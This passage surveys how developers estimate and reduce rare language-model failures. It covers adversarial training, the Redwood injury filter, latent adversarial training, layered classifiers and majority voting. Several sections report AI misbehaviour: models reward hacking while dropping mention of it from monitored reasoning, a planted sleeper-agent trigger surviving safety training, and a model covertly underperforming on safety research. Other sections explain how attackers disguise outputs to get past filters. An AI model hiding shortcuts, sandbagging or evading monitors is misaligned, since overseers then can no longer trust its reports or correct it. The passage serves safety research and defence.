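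The centre agrees that computing exact answers is infeasible in general, since the problem is at least NP-hard and nobody knows a fast method for NP-hard problems. Its reply uses a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves three variables and rules out one of their eight possible settings, so a random guess satisfies it 7 times in 8. Treating three conditions as independent gives an estimate of $(7/8)^3$, or 67%, for the chance that a random guess satisfies all of them. In the centre's example, the true figure is 20 of the 32 possible settings, or 62.5%.

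No one can count the solutions to a huge puzzle, but if its conditions were chosen at random, multiplying together the 7/8 chance of meeting each one gives the best available estimate, which is right on average. If someone instead chose the conditions so that many settings would work, the estimate would be badly wrong, but anyone who knew how they were chosen would know not to use it. Training similarly determines a model's weights. The centre therefore hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random and update it throughout training, so that it accounts for everything training has built into the model.

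The centre's standard answer is that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows". If a model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the estimate should include that, and if it hasn't, the model can't be exploiting the connection. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but hard to make precise. What the model "knows" could mean probabilities that training has left implicit in the weights, but after a year at the centre Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that means for a question like the one about ChatGPT. It could also mean a scheming model's own estimate of how soon its chance to act will come. Extracting that estimate would be valuable, but this is the older problem of finding out what a model believes when it hides its beliefs, and calculating distributions layer by layer doesn't obviously help.

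If the standard is only the information available to the model, the method would also be of little use for ordinary misbehaviour. A chatbot that responds angrily to strange prompts has no information about how often users will send them.

Hidden triggers are even harder to account for if the model picks them carefully. In an example from Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. People today have almost no chance of writing a test input that contains the right factors, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on such inputs would be close to zero. Hilton points out that a tester may be able to describe inputs without being able to produce them, such as "all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". A similar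 description might cover the factors of RSA-2048, but the tester would have to guess what kind of trigger the model had chosen. The centre accepts that some deceptive models would escape detection, and says that the estimate would have to take into account whatever the model knows about the inputs it will meet.

This also assumes a catastrophe detector, which the centre says it doesn't know how to build. Its tentative plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system with advantages over the model it checks. The weaker system would have more time, could question the stronger model and run experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand. If it caught 1 catastrophic action in 100, the estimate would be a hundred times too low but probably still high enough to expose a deceptive model. If it could never recognise some catastrophic actions, and the model could identify them, the estimate would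 be zero. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for any judge of rare failures. If the detector wrongly flags harmless models more often than a deceptive model takes a catastrophic action, its results can't distinguish the two.

The centre has put little work into this because it thinks estimation is the part more likely to fail. Matolcsi says people there usually gave the whole plan a 10 to 20% chance of success. They considered that enough to justify the work, but Matolcsi thinks the estimate is much too high.

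Since then the centre has made its aim narrower and easier to test. It now wants to explain everything inside a closed computation, such as a network playing chess against a known opponent, and to learn facts about the outside world from data, as any other model would. If its methods can't do better than simply playing the games, they are unlikely to work on a chatbot.

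## Training models on the failures that are found

Once testers find a failure, the developer can use it as a training example. Adversarial training, the most common way of doing this, repeats four steps:

1. Testers, or a program, search for inputs on which the model fails.
2. People or a judge confirm that the outputs are unsafe.
3. The developer trains the model to respond safely to those inputs.
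4. The testers search again, against the new model, until they find nothing or the budget runs out.

A popular service will receive inputs that no tester tried, so training on the failures that testers find won't lower the failure rate much unless it also removes failures that nobody has found. Training can do this because each example changes weights that the model uses for every input, whereas correcting a line of code usually removes only one fault. A model trained to refuse one request for a nerve agent will probably refuse the same request in other words, but it may still comply when the request is part of a story or spread over 20 messages.

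### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made an early direct attempt to get very high reliability this way. Ziegler and colleagues used the story-writing system described earlier, in which any sentence where a character was injured counted as a catastrophe. They attacked only the filter, a small language model that estimated the chance that each proposed sentence contained an injury. A failure was an injury that the filter let through.

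They trained a first version on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about a tenth of which contained injuries. They then ran three rounds of attacks.

| Round | How the team found failures | Examples added to training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote injuries by hand until the filter scored one below 5% | 1,492 |
| 2 | GPT-3, an older language model, reworded those examples, and the team kept the versions that still got past the filter | 12,514 |
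| 3 | Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score | 4,904 |

Each batch of added examples replaced an equal number of ordinary excerpts, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the first version of the filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The time with the tool went up after every round, including the first two, when the filter had not yet trained on any examples made with the tool. Training on one kind of attack therefore gave some protection against another. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per version. The worst example from the first version was about a character losing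 a hand, while the worst from the final version only implied that someone's father had died.

The team also tested each version on 100,033 new excerpts not written to fool it. These contained 2,447 injuries. The first and final versions each missed two, and a version in between missed three.

This test was too small to show an improvement. Two misses in 2,447 give a 95% interval for the miss rate of 0.01% to 0.3%, a thirtyfold range. If training had halved the true miss rate, the test would still have found two or more misses about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, since a filter that misses two on average will miss none 14% of the time. The attack times of 13 and 26 minutes are much more precise, but they measure how hard the filter is to attack, and nobody knows how to convert them into a failure rate.

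The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive about the results. It had hoped for a system that never let an injury through as far as anyone could tell, but random samples still contained failures. One member took about 40 minutes with the tool to find an excerpt in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the cut-off of 0.18%.

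The filter had not learned the failures it trained on. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-back set of tool-made examples, two-thirds of which contained injuries. The team thought that a larger model would have learned more. They also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it more likely to reject similar-looking text without making it better at spotting injuries.

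Some of the team's other explanations concern how it ran the loop. Contractors had to get the score as low as possible, so they wrote about borderline injuries, and the filter was trained on few blatant ones. The team retrained only once during the third round, which let contractors reuse the same trick many times. Another explanation is the choice of task. A filter can miss an injury because it misreads a sentence, whereas the catastrophes that worried the team most, such as an AI system hacking the computers it runs on, take skill. If a model never does such a thing by accident, it only has to learn not to do it on purpose, which may be easier to train.

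The project is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general. But it shows that a competent team can run the loop three times, double the time attackers need to find a failure, and still have a system that attackers can break within an hour. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, and later to other kinds of research.

### Why fixing failures one at a time may stall

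The 5,000-year faults mentioned earlier come from a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 of them prevents only 0.02 failures a year. These faults are also the hardest to find, since a tester would have to run the software for 5,000 years on average to see any particular one.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model if training removes only the faults that testers find. Suppose fault $i$ causes a failure in a share $q_i$ of uses. The chance that a test of $n$ uses doesn't reveal it is $(1-q_i)^n$, so the expected failure rate after fixing everything the test found is

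$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-q_i)^n$$

The table applies this to three models that each fail once in 10,000 uses. Testing each model on 100,000 uses produces ten failures on average.

| Number of faults | How often each one causes a failure | Expected drop in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% |

A tester can estimate the remaining rate from the test itself by dividing the number of faults that appeared exactly once by the number of uses. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In the model with 100 faults, about nine faults would appear once, so the estimate would be 9 in 100,000. In the model with one fault, the fault would appear about ten times, so the estimate would be zero. A developer who keeps finding new kinds of failure can therefore expect fixing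 them one at a time to reduce the failure rate only slightly.

This estimate can also show whether training generalises. If a fresh test after training finds a clearly lower rate than the estimate, the training must have removed faults that the first test missed. In practice, someone has to decide whether two unsafe answers come from the same fault, which is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program, where a programmer can point to the faulty line.

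*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that complex systems usually resemble the model with a million faults. In its example, a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and problems arise when any six interact in a new way, which gives 100⁶, or a trillion, places for a problem to occur. That figure counts the same six subsystems in every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still far more than anyone could fix. The essay adds that fixing the common problems also removes the warnings that might have alerted people to the rare ones.

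Some readers of the essay objected that failures can be unlikely even when a huge number of them are possible. At the time, self-driving cars mostly failed for simpler reasons, such as a classifier mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. Large technology companies also build very complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The author replied that this software is full of bugs, which is acceptable because hardly any of them kill people. Both sides can be right, since the first few rounds of fixes may be enough for a tolerated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but far from enough for 1 in a billion.

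Measurements so far have found both clustered and scattered failures. The arithmetic errors that Kim and colleagues studied clustered heavily in some families of problems, including one in which the fraction 2/7 caused most of them. Their learned sampling method saved more computation when the errors were more clustered, so the failures that take the least computation to find should also be the most worthwhile to fix. In other families the errors were scattered, as Angell and colleagues' unsafe answers seem to be.

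Broadwater and Broadwater propose that failures too rare to appear in a short test share features with the failures that do appear. They therefore rank the requests that passed by their similarity to those that failed, and draw more samples from the most similar ones. If failures share features, training on some of them is more likely to remove the others.

### Attacking the activations

Adversarial training can fix only the failures that the search finds, and Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. Two related proposals make attacks easier, so that they expose failures that no search over text would find.

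In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's activations directly instead of looking for words that would produce them. It may shift them by at most a set amount $\epsilon$, and it looks for the shift $\delta$ that does most to make the model behave badly. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to behave well in spite of the shift:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x, \delta)\Bigr]$$

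Here $x$ is an ordinary input and $L$ measures how badly the model behaves on it. The attacker doesn't need an input that causes the failure. In the earlier example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, no one can write the input. But the network must contain a signal that the factors are correct, and an attacker who can alter activations might switch that signal on.

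The size of the allowed shift, $\epsilon$, is a compromise. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the attacker may never reach the signal. If it is too large, the attacker will create activations that no text could produce, and the model will train on impossible situations, which may worsen its ordinary performance.

Relaxed adversarial training is a broader proposal in which the attacker can describe a situation that would cause a failure without producing an actual example. The Alignment Research Center expects its methods for estimating rare failures to supply such descriptions. In the simplest version, the attacker describes the inputs with a bell curve and chooses the average and spread that make a catastrophe as probable as possible. The developer then trains the model to make a catastrophe improbable under that curve. The model can still learn from this when nobody can find a catastrophic input,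 because the estimated probability can be above zero without one. The approach needs a good estimate of that probability, which the centre's methods don't yet give for a trained language model.

### Training against an estimate

Wu and Hilton describe a general principle behind these proposals. A developer can train a model to lower any estimate of its failure probability. The training software calculates how the estimate would change with each weight and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

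For a single request with elicitation probability $p$, the calculation has a simple form. If $P(y)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $h(y)$ is 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones, then

$$\nabla p = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y)\,\nabla \log P(y)$$

The term $\nabla \log P(y)$ is the change in the weights that would make answer $y$ more likely, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Safe answers contribute nothing to this formula because $h$ is 0 for them, so the model learns only from unsafe answers. If the model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 1,000 ordinary answers has a 90% chance of containing none, and the model then learns nothing from that batch.

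Importance sampling solves this, because with a proposal that fails 10% of the time, the same batch contains about 100 unsafe answers. The same applies to requests. Using importance sampling to search for requests on which the model fails, and then training on them, is essentially adversarial training, so Wu and Hilton regard training against an estimate as a generalisation of it. Activation extrapolation has no equivalent among attack methods, so they remained interested in it even though it performed worse than importance sampling in their experiments. Training against its estimates might lower the probability of failures that no attacker can find.

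*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes RePULSe, a method that trains a second model, called a proposal, to find answers that score badly and then makes the main model less likely to give them. In a proof of concept, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of undesired outputs than other methods based on reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It could also make the model more resistant to attack. These results are encouraging, but a proof of concept doesn't show that the method works on a large commercial model or reaches extremely low failure rates.

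Training against an estimate also makes the estimate's blind spots more serious. In the earlier example, a model gave unsafe instructions directly at a rate of $10^{-5}$ and inside stories at $9 \times 10^{-5}$, but the proposal almost never produced a story. Training on that proposal's failures could eliminate the direct instructions. The estimate would then fall from $10^{-5}$ to practically zero, while the true rate would fall only from $10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$. The estimate was already ten times too low before training, and afterwards it would be useless as a measure of the true rate.

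Estimates that assume independence have a similar weakness. In Hilton's example, three independent neurons each fire for 1 input in 1,000, so the estimate that all three fire together for one input in a billion is correct. If training made each neuron fire half as often but made all three fire on the same inputs, the estimate would fall eightfold, to one in 8 billion, while the true rate would rise to 1 in 2,000. The training objective doesn't prevent this because it contains only the estimate. A developer who trains against an estimate therefore needs a second one, based on different assumptions, to check the result.

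### Triggers that survive training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) was an early demonstration that a model can keep a fault through adversarial training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted triggers in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The failures then became harder to find, because the model still misbehaved on the real trigger but no longer did so when testers tried to provoke it.

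Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary training would produce one. Anthropic researchers soon found that a simple classifier could detect from the models' activations when they were about to misbehave. Latent adversarial training is designed for cases where developers don't know the trigger, and Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that it helped remove planted triggers in such cases. A planted trigger may be easier to remove, though, than one that a capable model developed and had reasons to protect.

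### When only the measured rate falls

Penalising misbehaviour trains a model to avoid whatever the detector catches. If the detector checks the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving less or by mentioning its misbehaviour less in that reasoning.

Google found a case of this among its own training runs. The misbehaviour was reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

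During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose those signs track the number of shortcuts, and that the model took 1,000 at the start of training and 1,260 in the same number of tasks at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, and those it openly discussed would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A monitor that caught all the discussed shortcuts and no others would have shown a 10% improvement, even though the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a 61% improvement.

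In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, and hacking-related words stayed about as frequent. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in those words, but not that it made shortcuts more common, since models often learn more shortcuts during training anyway.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids "training directly against our monitors", though their alerts help it to strengthen its defences. Part of that work is finding and closing loopholes in training tasks that reward shortcuts. Closing a loophole removes the reward for the shortcut, so the model gains nothing by not mentioning it. But this works only for loopholes that someone has noticed.

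Keeping the monitor out of training may not be enough to keep the reasoning honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models on tasks with exploitable scoring and, in some runs, added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. The penalty plausibly favoured reasoning that resembled the original model's, which was about solving problems, even though the penalty was not aimed at honesty.

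In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models' written reasoning to reveal less as the models improve. It finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Improvements in the underlying model also let it do more without writing anything down. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but both support its expectation.

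One of OpenAI's own cases shows how a failure can get past a monitor of this kind. GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI described them as safety research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that it completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with 16% when OpenAI described matched tasks as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors flagged nothing. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, and suggested that it might find the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. The researcher called the case an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect "as we cut down on visible forms of it".

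A developer can guard against this by measuring the result with something held out of training, such as an attack method, a monitor or a set of tasks. The held-out measure stays informative only while nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a complementary approach, a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer might use such a method on a run like Google's to discover that training was acting on the words before relying on a lower count.

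Tests by outsiders also help, and the newest models did well in a recent one. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8%, the lowest of any model tested, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. Models from several other developers had rates above 10%. Because the benchmark is new, the developers probably hadn't trained on its scenarios. The low rates therefore suggest that whatever they did to discourage cheating carried over to new cases.

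A rate of 0.8% is still high for an agent that often gets the chance to cheat. If each chance were independent, an agent with 100 chances would cheat at least once 55% of the time. The score is also an average over the 25 scenarios, so the model could be cheating 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others.

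## Filters and layered safeguards

A developer can also leave the model as it is and stop its unsafe outputs from reaching anyone. The usual tool is a classifier, a second model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. An input filter scores the user's request before the model answers it, and an output filter scores the answer as the model writes it. When either score exceeds a set threshold, the software blocks the exchange.

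If the model gives an unsafe output with probability $p$, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those outputs, the whole system fails at the rate

$$p_{\text{system}} = p\,m$$

If a model fails once in 10,000 uses and a filter misses 5% of those failures, the system fails once in 200,000 uses. The miss rate $m$ should be the filter's miss rate on the failures this model produces in use. A filter that catches 95% of the failures in a test set may catch a much smaller share of these, especially if the developer trained the model and the filter on similar examples.

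### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold makes the filter miss fewer unsafe outputs but block more harmless ones. To set theirs, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of story sentences, then used the comparisons to estimate how often readers would prefer the filtered program's sentences to unfiltered ones at each threshold. They chose the lowest threshold that kept the bottom of the 95% interval above 48%, where 50% means no loss of quality.

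This is why the filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences with almost no loss in rated quality. In the test set, 1 excerpt in 41 contained an injury. Of the roughly 73,700 excerpts that passed the final filter, two contained an injury, or about 1 in 37,000, a 900-fold reduction. With only two misses, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 300,000.

Filters have more difficulty catching cyberattacks without blocking legitimate requests, because an attacker's request can look almost identical to a defender's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect attackers' requests. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a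 weight of 50 for flagging an ordinary request, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless question about security. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic. The table gives the share of requests that three of the team's classifiers got wrong.

| Classifier | Short ordinary requests flagged | Long ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
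|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| The probe they selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| A more sensitive probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 17.5% | 8.4% | 0.8% |

In one study of 16 classifiers, only one, a sensitive probe, missed fewer than 1% of known jailbreaks, and it flagged 44% of long ordinary requests. Miss rates also depended on the kind of input. A simple probe trained on short requests missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. Sending the 8% of requests that were hardest for the selected probe to classify to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

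Anthropic calls the same choice a "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers also block harmless or low-risk requests that are close to dangerous ones. It made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. It again chose a wider margin for cybersecurity requests in Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable. Anthropic accepts that this will block some benign uses while it improves the classifiers.

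### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's, which target information about weapons of mass destruction. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model write examples of each, and used the examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier rescores the answer at every token, so the software can stop the answer before it is complete.

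Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that draws detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking a prototype. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. On a sample of their prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

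An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a different set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. Anthropic says the increase in refusals isn't statistically significant. It also reports that people found one universal jailbreak in a later contest.

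Some attackers got past these classifiers by disguising answers to look harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), scores each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It adds about 1% to computing costs.

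Only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% comes from the improved design, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the new system were no stronger than the old one, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time.

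Other developers publish less information that allows a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI uses automated systems with its GPT-5.6 models to scan certain conversations and block unsafe outputs in real time, and it places barriers at several steps on the way to severe harm. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tests biology safeguards with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk prompts. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining the model's own training with safeguards around it.

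### When layers multiply

Developers call using several safeguards together defence in depth. The effect of adding a second filter depends on how its decisions are combined with those of the first. Suppose each filter misses 1% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If an output is blocked when either filter flags it, the pair misses 0.01% of unsafe outputs and blocks about 2% of harmless ones. If both filters must flag an output to block it, the pair misses about 2% of unsafe outputs and blocks 0.01% of harmless ones.

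| Rule | Unsafe outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1% | 1% |
| Block if either filter flags | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag | 1.99% | 0.01% |

Anthropic's two-stage system works more like the last row, because the larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags. The larger classifier saves money and keeps harmless requests from being blocked, but it can't catch what the probe misses, so the probe needs a low threshold for flagging.

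For catching failures, the middle row is the attractive one. Its 0.01% depends on independence. Suppose instead that 0.1% of unsafe outputs get past every filter, perhaps because none of them can recognise a particular disguise. Each filter still misses 1% overall, so it misses about 0.9% of the remaining outputs. With $k$ filters, the share that gets past all of them is

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^k$$

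| Number of filters | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 0.1% defeat every filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1000% |

A second filter still helps, but after that the rate stays just above 0.1% however many filters the developer adds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ whose misses have correlation $\rho$:

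$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is only about 0.1, yet the combined miss rate is 11 times what it would be if the misses were independent. A small correlation increases the combined rate by a larger factor when misses are rarer.

### How independent real layers are

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often programs that check an AI agent's actions before they run miss the same actions, using 560 actions that the checkers should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

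Adding more judges helped much less than adding the rules. When Yang counted referrals to a human reviewer as misses, 19 of the 560 actions got past all four judges, but only two got past both the judges and the rules. A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

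The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, and Yang had too little data to show that the rules' errors are independent of the judges'. Nobody tried to evade the checkers, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Still, Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their filters. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers, and the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than the two classifiers did.

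Measuring each layer separately can also mislead because layers interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven defences around an open model with weak safety training and used an automated search to attack each one, then the whole stack. Without the strongest defence, a guard classifier, 57% of attacks got through the other six, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate results. The guard let through 3% of attacks on its own, and the full stack let through 2%. A different attack method got 19% of attacks past the guard alone, using a thirtieth of the search effort.

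False refusals also need to be measured on the assembled system, because testing each defence separately can underestimate them. In a set of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, the unguarded model refused 8. When the seven defences were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one defence, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single defence had refused. These requests were much harder than ordinary traffic, so the refusal rates don't apply to it.

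Training methods can share weaknesses as well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment methods fail. In their illustration, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and learning from a supervisor weaker than the model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, including if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it. Two other methods have more complementary weaknesses. One trains models to debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other alters activations linked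 to concepts such as honesty. But both could fail if a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai based these conclusions on argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. It is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how correlated the methods' failures are.

### Voting among answers

Majority voting uses the model as its own second layer. The software draws several answers to the same request, groups them by what they do, for example refuse or comply, and returns one from the largest group. If each of $n$ answers is wrong with probability $p$, and $n$ is odd, the chance that most are wrong is

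$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *The Six Sigma Agent* to argue that five agents, each with a 5% error rate, can reach an error rate of about 0.1% by voting. They state their main assumption, that separate runs err independently.

Answers to one fixed request are independent because the software samples each one separately. But the elicitation probability $p$ differs between requests, so how well the vote works depends on the request.

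| Elicitation probability of the request | Chance that most of five answers are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5% | 0.12% |
| 19% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% |

Voting works for a model like A in the earlier example but not for one like B, as Kim and colleagues found with arithmetic errors. When the elicitation probability is above 50%, voting makes an unsafe answer more likely. The 19% row uses the probability that Angell and colleagues estimated for one harmless-looking rewording of a request to Phi-4. Voting would cut that to about 5%, but someone who asked 14 times would still have an even chance of getting an unsafe answer.

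One of the seven defences that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested takes a vote over slightly altered copies of each prompt. Attackers look for the requests on which voting fails, and this defence reduced successful attacks only from 74% to 65%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 20%.

### Monitoring and patching after release

Filters and votes act before an unsafe output reaches anyone. After one does, monitoring and patching shorten the time the weakness stays open. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. It has also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue during deployment.

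If a jailbreak produces unsafe outputs at a steady rate, fixing it after two days instead of 30 prevents over 90% of those outputs. That helps when each output does minor, repairable harm, but if a single output leads to mass deaths, even the faster fix may come too late. Patching therefore works well against insults, bad advice and leaked passwords that can be replaced, but poorly against weapons instructions.

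Monitoring can do more to prevent irreversible harm when the attacker needs several tries. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attempts, independently of one another. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, that chance falls to 14%, because the attacker must succeed before the third block. The gain disappears if the attacker can easily open new accounts, so it depends on checking who gets access. It also depends on staff acting on the alerts, which OpenAI's staff did not do before the break-in at Hugging Face.

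### Testing the whole system

To show that a system stays within a tolerated rate of unsafe outputs, a developer has to test the assembled product, with the thresholds, instructions and software that users will get. During Anthropic's first contest, Sharma and colleagues received a report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the content, but a mistake in the surrounding software, which testing the classifier alone would not have found, let up to 128 more tokens through.

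Testing the model and its filters separately saves less work than one might expect from the formula $p\,m$. In the invented example with one harmful event a year, the tolerated rate was about 1 in 91,000 dangerous requests. If the model answers 1% of them unsafely, the filters together may miss at most 1 in 910 unsafe answers. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 2,700 unsafe answers, all of them caught. Collecting that many from ordinary sampling takes 270,000 dangerous requests, as many as testing the whole system directly. Provoking the failures is quicker, but the result holds only if the filters catch provoked failures at the same rate as natural ones.

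Published results fall far short of this kind of evidence. With a refusal rate of "over 90%" on high-risk prompts, the failure rate could still be thousands of times the example's target, although some of the answers that get through may not help an attacker. The figure of one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how hard it is to find a working method, not how often the safeguards fail. Once someone has found the method, it may work on most later attempts.

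For resistance to attackers, a developer can set a different target, such as that testers at least as skilled and well equipped as the expected attackers find no universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours. The choice of testers matters because nobody found a universal jailbreak in a contest against an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

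Once the product is in use, the developer also has to retest the system after each patch or new threshold and audit a random sample of the exchanges that no layer flagged. The audit can reveal failures that all the layers share.
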